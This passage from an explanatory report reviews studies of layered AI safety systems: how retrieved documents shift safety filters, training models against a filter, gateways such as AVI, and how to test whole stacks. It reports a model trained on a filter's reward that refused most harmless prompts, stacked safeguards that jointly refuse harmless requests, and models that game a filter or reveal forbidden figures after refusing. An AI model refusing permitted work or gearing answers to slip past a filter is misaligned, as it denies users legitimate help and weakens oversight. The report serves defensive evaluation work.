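| Retrieval, filter reads only the query | 10% | 9.2% | 0.92% |
| Retrieval, filter reads the documents too | 17.3% | 9.2% | 1.59% |

Most of the increase comes from the model, so keeping the documents from the filter would prevent less than half of it. The independence assumption is also less plausible in the last row, because the same documents now influence both layers. If a reassuring passage leads the filter to pass a query and the model to answer it, the two layers will fail together more often than independence implies. With a correlation of 0.3, the last figure would be 4.9 percent.

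A single document caused many of the flips, and increasing the number to ten added few more. Random documents caused fewer flips than relevant ones in three of the input filters but more in the other two. An embedding-based retriever caused fewer flips than the keyword retriever, though still a substantial number. The length and relevance of the documents therefore can't fully explain the flips.

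The researchers also took 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, partly from XSTest, and added passages in the same way. The input filters changed about 14 percent of their judgements, but only a third of these changes were from right to wrong. On average, the passages reduced false alarms on harmless queries and increased misses on harmful ones, much as a higher threshold for flagging queries would. The researchers suggest that filters may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may tend to judge complicated inputs safe.

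An operator could try to compensate by lowering the filter's threshold for prompts that contain documents. The study didn't test this. At best, a lower threshold would correct the average shift, but not the filter's inconsistency from one query to the next.

### Whether a filter should see the documents

An input filter that checks only for harmful requests has little reason to read retrieved documents, because they don't change what the user intended. AWS's guidance already puts the input check before retrieval, and a stack built that way avoids the extra misses at the input filter. An operator who wants to find planted instructions or dangerous content in the documents can check each passage separately, so that the passages don't affect the judgement of the query.

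The choice is harder for an output filter. It often needs the question to judge the answer, as the harmless answer about choking an opponent in judo showed, but the question can also bias its verdict. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in South-East Asian languages, found that Llama Guard 3 was more likely to call an answer harmful when the prompt was harmful, regardless of whether the answer was harmful. The filter also tended to underestimate the harm in answers to innocent-looking prompts.

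Documents usually add less than the question does, because the answer already contains whatever the model took from them. An exception is an answer such as "Follow the steps in the second document", which looks harmless alone but depends on a document the user can open. An operator whose chatbot links to its sources could check the linked passages separately.

She et al. tried two ways of making filters cope with documents, and neither helped much. One was to let GPT-oss-120B reason for longer, which lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points as an input filter and 1.5 as an output filter. Its miss rate was still higher with documents than without them. The smaller GPT-oss model often reached its token limit while reasoning, and it gave no verdict in about 20 percent of cases.

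The other remedy was an instruction to ignore retrieved passages. It lowered the flip rate for three of the five input filters and all five output filters. But for four of the input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong.

The study doesn't establish why these remedies failed, but it may be because both leave the documents in the filter's input. If training has taught a filter to associate informative prose with safe content, a sentence in the prompt won't change its weights. Leaving the documents out takes less compute and is more dependable whenever the filter doesn't need them.

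### Training a model for the filter behind it

Training affects which answers an output filter has to check. A developer who knows a filter will be used might train the model to avoid being blocked, which Ball and Haupt argue can make the whole system worse. Suppose the filter blocks answers with a harm score of 0.5 or more. Answers that score 0.49 and 0.02 both pass, so training that rewards only passing does not favor the clearly safe one. It may leave many answers just below the threshold, where a small scoring error is enough to block a harmless answer or pass a harmful one.

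This drift is argued for rather than measured, because Ball and Haupt did not test a model trained only to avoid being blocked. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a close equivalent. Qwen's developers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 if their filter called both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In the mode without visible reasoning, refusals rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. The test contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, but even if the model refused every harmful prompt, it must have refused at least about 64 percent of the harmless ones to reach that figure.

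The model became safe by refusing nearly everything, which is a different problem from drifting towards the threshold. When the developers changed the reward to also measure helpfulness and penalise refusals, refusals fell to 5.3 percent. One judge rated 98.1 percent of the answers safe, up from 64.7 percent before training, and a stricter judge rated 86.5 percent safe, up from 47.5 percent. With a reward for helpfulness, the model can no longer score well just by refusing. This reward could also bring back the incentive to write answers that only just pass, but the report doesn't show where the answers fell relative to the threshold.

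Ball and Haupt's alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers that are far from the threshold on either side. It rests on a theorem that holds if, as an answer's harm score rises, blocking it never becomes less valuable and showing it never becomes more valuable, and if the operator has set the threshold at the score where blocking and showing are equally valuable. Under these conditions, the system's decisions are least valuable when an answer scores exactly at the threshold, and moving the score away from it in either direction never reduces their value.

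Suppose a filter scores 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be the true probability that an answer is harmful. Showing the answer scores (1 − t) − t, or 1 − 2t, on average, and blocking it scores 2t − 1, so the better choice scores |1 − 2t|. This is 0.8 when t is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when t is 0.5, because showing and blocking are then equally likely to be correct.

The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

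R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|,

where u is a helpfulness score from a reward model and t is now the filter's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe. An answer at 0.49 earns only 0.01 from the second term, and one at 0.02 earns 0.48. An answer at 0.98 also earns 0.48, since the filter should have no trouble blocking it.

Ball and Haupt trained four open models with this reward, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The 7,880 training prompts mixed jailbreaks, ordinary instructions and harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then scored what the user would receive, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harm. A blocked answer counted as harmless but got the lowest score for helpfulness. The "before" figures are for the original models behind the same filter.

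| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harm fell for all four models, and helpfulness hardly changed except for a modest gain in the smallest. As intended, the training also raised the share of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to jailbreak prompts that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, from 87 to 97 percent.

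It is less clear that avoiding the threshold caused the improvement. Ball and Haupt also trained the models with the helpfulness score alone. For Qwen2.5 7B, this gave 2.76 for helpfulness and 0.03 for harm, practically the same as Boundary Guidance. The smallest model did slightly better on both measures without the threshold term. Only Gemma clearly benefited from the term, with a harm score of 0.04 with it and 0.11 without it. Each result comes from a single training run.

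Dropping the helpfulness score and keeping only the threshold term worked about as well for the three larger models, but the smallest started refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness fell to 1.40. A larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, also became less helpful when trained against a weaker filter, the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma. Harm fell, but helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variant shows the risk of a model relying on its filter. This variant rewarded more obviously harmful answers to prompts that a classifier labelled unsafe, so that the filter would catch the answers more easily. For the largest model, the filter blocked 305 answers instead of 33, but it missed some, and the model's harm score rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Without the filter, users would also have received the 305 blocked answers.

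RLHF teaches models to use refusal phrases, such as apologies, and these can mislead a filter. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that in two collections of training data for filters, refusal phrases in answers to harmful prompts appeared almost exclusively in answers labelled harmless. A filter can learn from this to treat an apology as a sign of safety, even when harmful instructions follow. This may explain why a filter missed one harmful answer that began with an apology for having to provide the information and then explained how to join illegal online communities. A change in how a model refuses can therefore affect a filter's accuracy even if the filter stays the same.

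### Order, variety and retesting

If all layers read the same text and can only pass or block it, their order doesn't change which queries get through, because a query has to pass them all. Order then affects only cost and delay, so the cheapest filter should usually come first. Order matters more when a layer changes what later layers receive, as retrieval, masking and system prompts do. For the household shop, a sensible order would be to check the customer's message alone, retrieve the documents, check each passage separately, generate the answer, and then check the answer together with the question.

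Layers that change the prompt can also combine to refuse harmless prompts that no layer refuses alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The safeguards included a safety classifier, a cautious system prompt and a method that scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

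The researchers attribute this to the layers that affect how the model answers, because a cautious prompt and scrambled text can together cause refusals that neither causes alone. They consider the same parts in a different order to be a different system, although they did not test another order. The exact figures are a poor guide to a modern product, but they show that an operator can't calculate over-refusal by adding up the results of separate tests.

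An operator choosing another filter should ask what it catches that the existing layers miss. Yang started with stacks of three language models and added either the text patterns or a fourth language model. Across four such stacks, the patterns caught 86 actions that had got through, and the fourth model caught 22. If referrals to a person count as catches, the patterns' lead narrows to 31 against 21. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the patterns' own miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but the stacks caught nothing new. The language models had already caught almost all of the extra cases.

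A filter that works differently from the others is no use if it doesn't cover the subject. The text patterns missed 52.9 percent of harmful actions in a collection they had not been written for, so a language model behind them would have had to catch more than half of the harmful actions without help. The better choice is a filter that works differently and also performs reasonably well on the operator's own traffic.

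Changing one layer is a reason to retest the others. Yining She and colleagues found that an output filter's consistency depended on which model had written the answers. Answers from Gemma 7B led to the fewest changed verdicts in two versions of Llama Guard but the most in GPT-oss-20B. A model trained with Boundary Guidance depends even more on its filter, since answers far from Llama Guard 2's threshold may be close to another filter's. Ball and Haupt leave open whether this happens.

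Sometimes a layer changes without the operator's knowledge. In Yang's study, 50 of 112 batches from one language model came from a different version than the one requested. In 36 of those, the only sign was the version field in the response. Operators who use a model through an online service should log that field and rerun their tests when it changes.

The retest has to cover the assembled stack and record each layer's decision on each prompt, so that the operator can count shared failures directly. It also has to be large. If a change to the document collection raised the share of harmful answers from 0.92 to 1.59 percent, as in the example, the operator would need about 4,300 harmful prompts before the change and a new set of 4,300 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the 5 percent significance level.

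## What tests of whole stacks show

To measure a stack's effect, researchers need to run the same prompts with and without the safeguards and count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Published tests of combined systems tend to leave out at least one of these.

### The AVI gateway

AVI is a gateway, a program that sits between an application and a language model and checks what passes in each direction. *Innovative Guardrails for Generative AI* (Shvetsova, Katalshov and Lee, 2025) describes a prototype built around xAI's Grok-2 model. An input check screens for attacks, forbidden subjects and personal data. A retriever can then add trusted documents to the prompt. Two more checks screen the model's answer, one for factual errors and irrelevance and the other for harmful content.

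The design combines the results into a single number:

risk = w₁ × input risk + w₂ × output risk + w₃ × probability of a factual error + w₄ × (1 − faithfulness to the documents) + w₅ × (1 − relevance).

The operator chooses the weights w₁ to w₅ and two risk thresholds. If an answer's risk is below the lower threshold, the answer passes. If the risk is between the two, a second model rewrites the answer. If it reaches the upper threshold, the user gets an error message.

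A weighted sum can hide a serious problem. Suppose every weight is 0.2 and someone gets accurate instructions for making a poisonous gas by asking an innocent-looking question. The answer might score 1 for output risk and 0 on every other measure, for a total of 0.2. A harmless answer that is completely off topic would get the same total. The researchers note that an operator could use the highest score instead of the sum, which would avoid this.

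The paper's two main results are large reductions.

| Test | Prompts | Without AVI | With AVI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks from AdvBench | 95 | 78% (estimated) | 14% | 82% |
| Average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts | 150 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 75% |

The 82 percent reduction is weak evidence because the researchers estimated the starting rate of about 78 percent from published benchmark reports instead of running the 95 attacks on Grok-2 alone. If the true rate was 30 percent, the fall to 14 percent was a reduction of only 53 percent. Safety-trained models usually refuse AdvBench's bare requests, so a rate near 78 percent is plausible only if the prompts included jailbreaks. The paper calls the attacks prompt injections, but AdvBench mostly contains requests for forbidden content, not attempts to override an operator's instructions. The 14 percent figure,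 which means about 13 attacks succeeded despite the gateway, is more useful.

To measure toxicity, the researchers used Perspective API to score Grok-2's answers with and without the gateway. The 75 percent is a reduction in the average score, not in the number of toxic answers. AVI changed or blocked about 65 percent of the answers. If the replacements all scored zero, the remaining answers must have averaged 0.51, just above the usual cut-off for toxic text. If the replacements scored 0.1, the rest averaged 0.33.

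Replacing two-thirds of the answers may have been right for these prompts, since an average of 0.72 suggests that most of them invited abuse. But the test included no harmless prompts, so a gateway that blocked everything would have scored even better.

The output filter evidently caused the reduction in toxicity. There is no sign that retrieval reduced harm. Shvetsova and colleagues judged retrieval by reading answers based on six pairs of rules and documents. In all three examples they print, Grok-2 refused both with and without the documents. The documents made the refusals more informative. One refusal, for example, explained the health risks of eating disorders to someone who had asked for a blog post promoting them.

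Retrieval accounted for most of the delay. Across 50 queries on an ordinary Apple computer, the gateway added about 85 milliseconds without retrieval and 450 with it.

A smaller test used 20 easy factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and the paper lists 18 of Grok-2's answers as wrong. That is hard to believe of any recent model, and it raises doubts about how carefully the team measured its results.

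### What AVI's perfect filter score means

*Decoupling Intelligence from Governance* (Katalshov, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on 150 questions about company accounts from FinanceBench, a public test set. It paired each question with an invented rule that forbade the answer, so a question about a company's revenue came with a rule against disclosing revenue. The test therefore measures how well a system withholds information that its operator wants kept private, not how well it avoids toxic or dangerous answers.

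GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer complied with the rule. Over three runs, compliance rose from 63.7 percent without AVI to 83.2 percent with it, cutting violations by more than half. The improvement is too large to be chance, even if each of the 150 questions is counted only once.

The comparison favors AVI, though, because the model without AVI had no governance layer and complied mostly by accident, by giving vague answers. A fairer comparison would have put the rules in that model's system prompt. The rules average 50 tokens each, so even 150 of them would total about 7,500 tokens, which many current models can handle easily.

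AVI's input filter compares the embedding of a question with those of the rules. The paper reports perfect precision (the share of flagged questions that broke a rule) and perfect recall (the share of rule-breaking questions that the filter flagged). But every question in the test broke a rule, so a filter that flagged every message would also have got a perfect score.

Even the perfect recall is doubtful, because the researchers attribute 18 of the 75 failures they analyzed to questions that matched no rule, which would put recall at about 96 percent. Elsewhere, they count 84 failures in 500 answers instead of 75 in 450. They also name the underlying model as GPT-4o in one place and as Cotype Pro 2.5, from the Russian company MWS AI, in another.

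When the filter flags a question, the software adds the matching rule to the prompt, with strict instructions not to reveal, estimate or calculate the forbidden figure. The model then writes the reply, instead of the software returning a fixed refusal. In effect, the filter is a retriever that chooses a system prompt. In an earlier configuration without the strict instructions, the model worked out restricted figures from what it had learned in training.

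If the filter really had caught every question, a prepared refusal would have brought compliance to 100 percent. Most of the remaining violations therefore occurred because the model was allowed to write a more helpful reply. In 41 of the 75 failures, it included prohibited information as an aside or an example. In another 11, it first refused, then gave the figure anyway. The paper does not report compliance for the filter alone or for the strict instructions alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 19.5-point improvement.

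A second test, which did include harmless messages, used 201 questions in Russian and 1,000 moderation rules. The filter flagged 134 of the 136 questions it should have blocked, but also 62 of the 65 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 95.4 percent.

The researchers calculated that raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.55 would lower the false alarm rate to about 31 percent while still catching at least 95 percent of the questions that should be blocked. They chose this threshold after seeing the results, so it might work less well on new questions. The results by category add up to 190 correct catches and 12 false alarms, but the reported totals are 134 and 62.

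The code page for *AVI* (Katalshov, Shvetsova and colleagues) gives sample rules with thresholds of 0.40 and 0.42. An operator who copied these without testing them on harmless messages could block nearly everything.

AVI's effect on speed depends on the hardware. With a powerful graphics processor, replies took 4.1 seconds on average with AVI and 15 seconds without it, probably because refusals are short. On a laptop-class processor, replies took 25 seconds with AVI and about 20 without it.

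AVI's clearest advantage is that an operator can add a rule in about ten minutes, including human review. The researchers estimate that retraining a model takes at least ten hours. They describe this as a speed-up of about 1,440 times, but ten hours is only 60 times as long as ten minutes.

### Pipelines tested in pieces

Wildflare GuardRail, described in *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025), covers more steps than AVI. It rejects unsafe questions, adds retrieved documents, checks the answer for invented facts, and tries to repair any it finds. Simple programs can also edit the answer, for example by adding a warning about dangerous links. The three models that detect and repair problems are all versions of Fox-1, which has only 1.6 billion parameters.

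The experiments test each part separately.

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting unsafe questions | About as good as OpenAI's moderation service |
| Detecting invented facts | 78% accuracy |
| Repairing answers with invented facts | 80.7% repaired |
| Finding links in answers | 100% accuracy |
| Telling safe links from unsafe ones | 83.3% accuracy |

These figures cannot be combined into a result for the whole pipeline. The 78 percent is the detector's accuracy on true and false answers together, so the share of false answers it catches could be higher or lower. If it did catch 78 percent of the answers with invented facts, and the repair model fixed 80.7 percent of those, the pipeline would fix about 63 percent of all answers with invented facts. But the repair model might do worse on the answers that reach it in practice, and it might spoil correct answers that the detector wrongly flags.

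The link check found links of any kind with 100 percent accuracy, which the abstract describes as accuracy in handling malicious links. The check took about one second per answer and did much better than the language models Han and colleagues tried for the same task. Mistral-7B, the best of those models at finding links, found 92 percent but correctly judged the safety of only 46 percent.

Wildflare checks answers only for invented facts. It has no output filter for toxic or dangerous content because Han and colleagues reason that well-developed models rarely produce it. That assumption is risky in a system with retrieval, since An and colleagues found that retrieval made most of the models they tested more harmful. Wildflare's input check would stop some harmful questions, but Han and colleagues don't report how often models gave harmful answers with or without Wildflare.

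*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for correcting answers that are already harmful. A router classifies the harm as one of six kinds, such as violence or social bias, and sends the answer to a corrector trained for that kind. The router and the correctors are adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Each adapter takes effect only after a marker in the text, so the system can reuse the computation the model has already done on the conversation.

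This saves time. With ordinary adapters, the wait before a correction begins grows with the length of the conversation. With these, it stays constant.

The evidence on safety is less clear. The router reached an F1 score above 80 percent on three public datasets, but the reference labels came from another safety classifier, IBM's Granite Guardian, so the score measures agreement with that classifier. Two language models evaluated the corrections by comparing each one with the original harmful answer, so a correction can easily be rated better and still be harmful.

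The trained correctors also did about as well as the same Granite models given only an instruction to correct the answer, so the training seems to have added little to the quality of the corrections.

Each test example pairs a safe answer with an unsafe one, which the system has to correct. The results therefore give little evidence of how often it would rewrite an answer that was already safe. The system also corrects only one kind of harm per answer, so a reply that is both violent and prejudiced may still contain one of the two after correction. It has no retrieval or input filter, so it could serve as the last layer of a stack, but its results don't show how a whole stack performs.

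### What developers document

The companies that build the leading models combine several safeguards and publish some figures about them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists three for GPT-6 Astra: refusals learned in training, safety classifiers around the model, and searches for misuse after it has happened. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, much like Anthropic's probes. For Astra, it put more work into the training and into safeguards that take account of several conversations at once. It had a strong reason to do so, since Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

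Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the difference to new training techniques, which is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways too. The figures do not show how many of the requests the models did not refuse led to harmful answers, or how many of them a classifier would have stopped.

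Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, users are told whenever a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic writes in its account of the classifiers that this model is now Claude Opus 5 for biology requests. The number of rerouted requests is a poor measure of the harm prevented, because that depends on what Opus 5 tells the user.

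Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cybersecurity tasks. It says the model's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that its users can look for security flaws in source code. The safeguards still block searching for flaws in compiled programs, a method more common among attackers.

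None of these figures compares harmful answers from the same model with its filters on and off. Outside testers still get past some developers' deployed safeguards, though other developers' safeguards held up in the tests that Timm, Struppek and colleagues describe in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

### Switching each layer on and off

None of the studies reported here switches feedback training, retrieval and filtering on and off separately. Sharma and colleagues came closest in their work on constitutional classifiers, measuring safety training, the input filter and the output filter in turn, but their system had no retrieval. Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared different arrangements of one filter and left the model unchanged.

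Three layers, each on or off, give 2³ = 8 configurations. The table lists an invented rate of harmful answers for each configuration. These rates follow the directions found in earlier studies, where training and filters lowered harm and retrieval raised it.

| Feedback training | Retrieval | Filters | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 40% |
| On | Off | Off | 2% |
| Off | On | Off | 45% |
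| Off | Off | On | 6% |
| On | On | Off | 9% |
| On | Off | On | 0.4% |
| Off | On | On | 8% |
| On | On | On | 2% |

In this example, adding the filters cuts harmful answers by 34 percentage points for the bare model, but by only 1.6 points for a model that has already had feedback training. A vendor could advertise the larger figure, although most customers would add the filters to a trained model and get the smaller one.

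An operator can decide which layers to keep by removing them one at a time from the full stack. Removing the filters would raise the rate of harmful answers from 2 to 9 percent, and removing the training would raise it to 8 percent. Removing retrieval would lower it to 0.4 percent, so the operator could weigh the 1.6 percentage points that retrieval adds against the value of better-informed answers.

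The reduction from 40 to 2 percent can be divided among the layers by averaging each layer's contribution over all six orders in which they can be added, since a single order can make any layer look more or less important than it is. Economists call this average the Shapley value. On average, training lowers the rate by 21.6 points and the filters lower it by 20.1, while retrieval raises it by 3.7, for a total reduction of 38 points.

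The eight rates would also show whether the layers share failures. If the filters failed independently of the other layers, they would let through the same share of harmful answers from the bare model as from the trained model with retrieval. They let through 15 percent (6/40) of those from the bare model and 22 percent (2/9) of those from the trained model with retrieval.

### Setting up a fair comparison

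Feedback training is the hardest layer to switch off. A model trained only on web text may continue a question instead of answering it, and a judge would count many of these continuations as harmless. Researchers should therefore use an earlier version of the same model that has learned to answer questions from examples but has had no feedback training. An operator with access only to the finished model cannot run four of the eight configurations, which is probably one reason the comparison is missing.

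Retrieval should use the same documents and retriever throughout, and the system prompt should stay the same except for the retrieved passages. The table treats the input and output filters as one layer. Testing them separately would double the configurations to 16. The researchers should set the filters' thresholds before the test, using prompts that are not in it.

The harmful prompts need to test all three layers. Blunt requests alone would make the training look strong and barely test the filters, so the set should include jailbreaks too. It should also include questions that the documents answer, such as questions about the dangerous mixtures named in the household shop's safety sheets.

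Every configuration should also receive harmless prompts, to measure over-refusal. Some should be ordinary customer questions, and others should sound dangerous, like those in XSTest. The researchers would count how many go unanswered and check whether the answers to the rest are still useful.

The judge should be independent of the filters. It also has to be very accurate when harmful answers are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 percent and the judge wrongly labels 1 percent of the harmless answers as harmful. The measured rate would be about 2 percent, and about half of the flagged answers would be harmless. People should check every answer that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

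Comparing a single pair of trained and untrained models may also give a misleading result. Fraser and colleagues got quite different rates from models that differed only in their random seed, so researchers should repeat the training with different seeds if their budget allows. Otherwise, the result applies to one model and may not hold for the training method in general.

### How many prompts the test needs

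A test on 150 prompts, the size of AVI's main tests, is too small to measure rare failures. Even if none of the answers were harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 2 percent.

To compare two configurations with harm rates p₁ and p₂, each needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

harmful prompts. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, which means that two equally safe configurations would appear to differ in only one test in 20. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For rates of 1 and 2 percent, the formula gives

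n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

The eight configurations would therefore need about 18,400 answers to harmful prompts. The same number of answers to harmless prompts would be enough to detect a rise in over-refusal from 5 to 7 percent, bringing the total to 36,800. A model could generate that many fairly easily, but labeling them by hand would be a lot of work.

Detecting a small difference takes many more prompts than detecting a large one. In the invented table, 2,300 prompts per configuration would be far more than enough to show that removing the filters raises harm from 2 to 9 percent. Reliably distinguishing 2 percent from 2.5 percent takes about 13,800 prompts per configuration.

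If the judge errors described above go uncorrected, telling 1 from 2 percent takes about 3,900 prompts per configuration. Without those errors, comparing the full stack with each of the three versions that lack one layer takes about 3,100, because making three comparisons requires a stricter significance level to guard against chance differences.

Using the same prompts in every configuration can reduce the number of prompts needed, because researchers can then compare results prompt by prompt. About 800 are enough in the best case, where every prompt that gets a harmful answer from the safer configuration also gets one from the other. Researchers can't know beforehand how much the failures will overlap, so 2,300 is a sensible starting point.

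Repeating the same prompts is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Three runs of 150 questions produce 450 answers but test the stack on only 150 questions.
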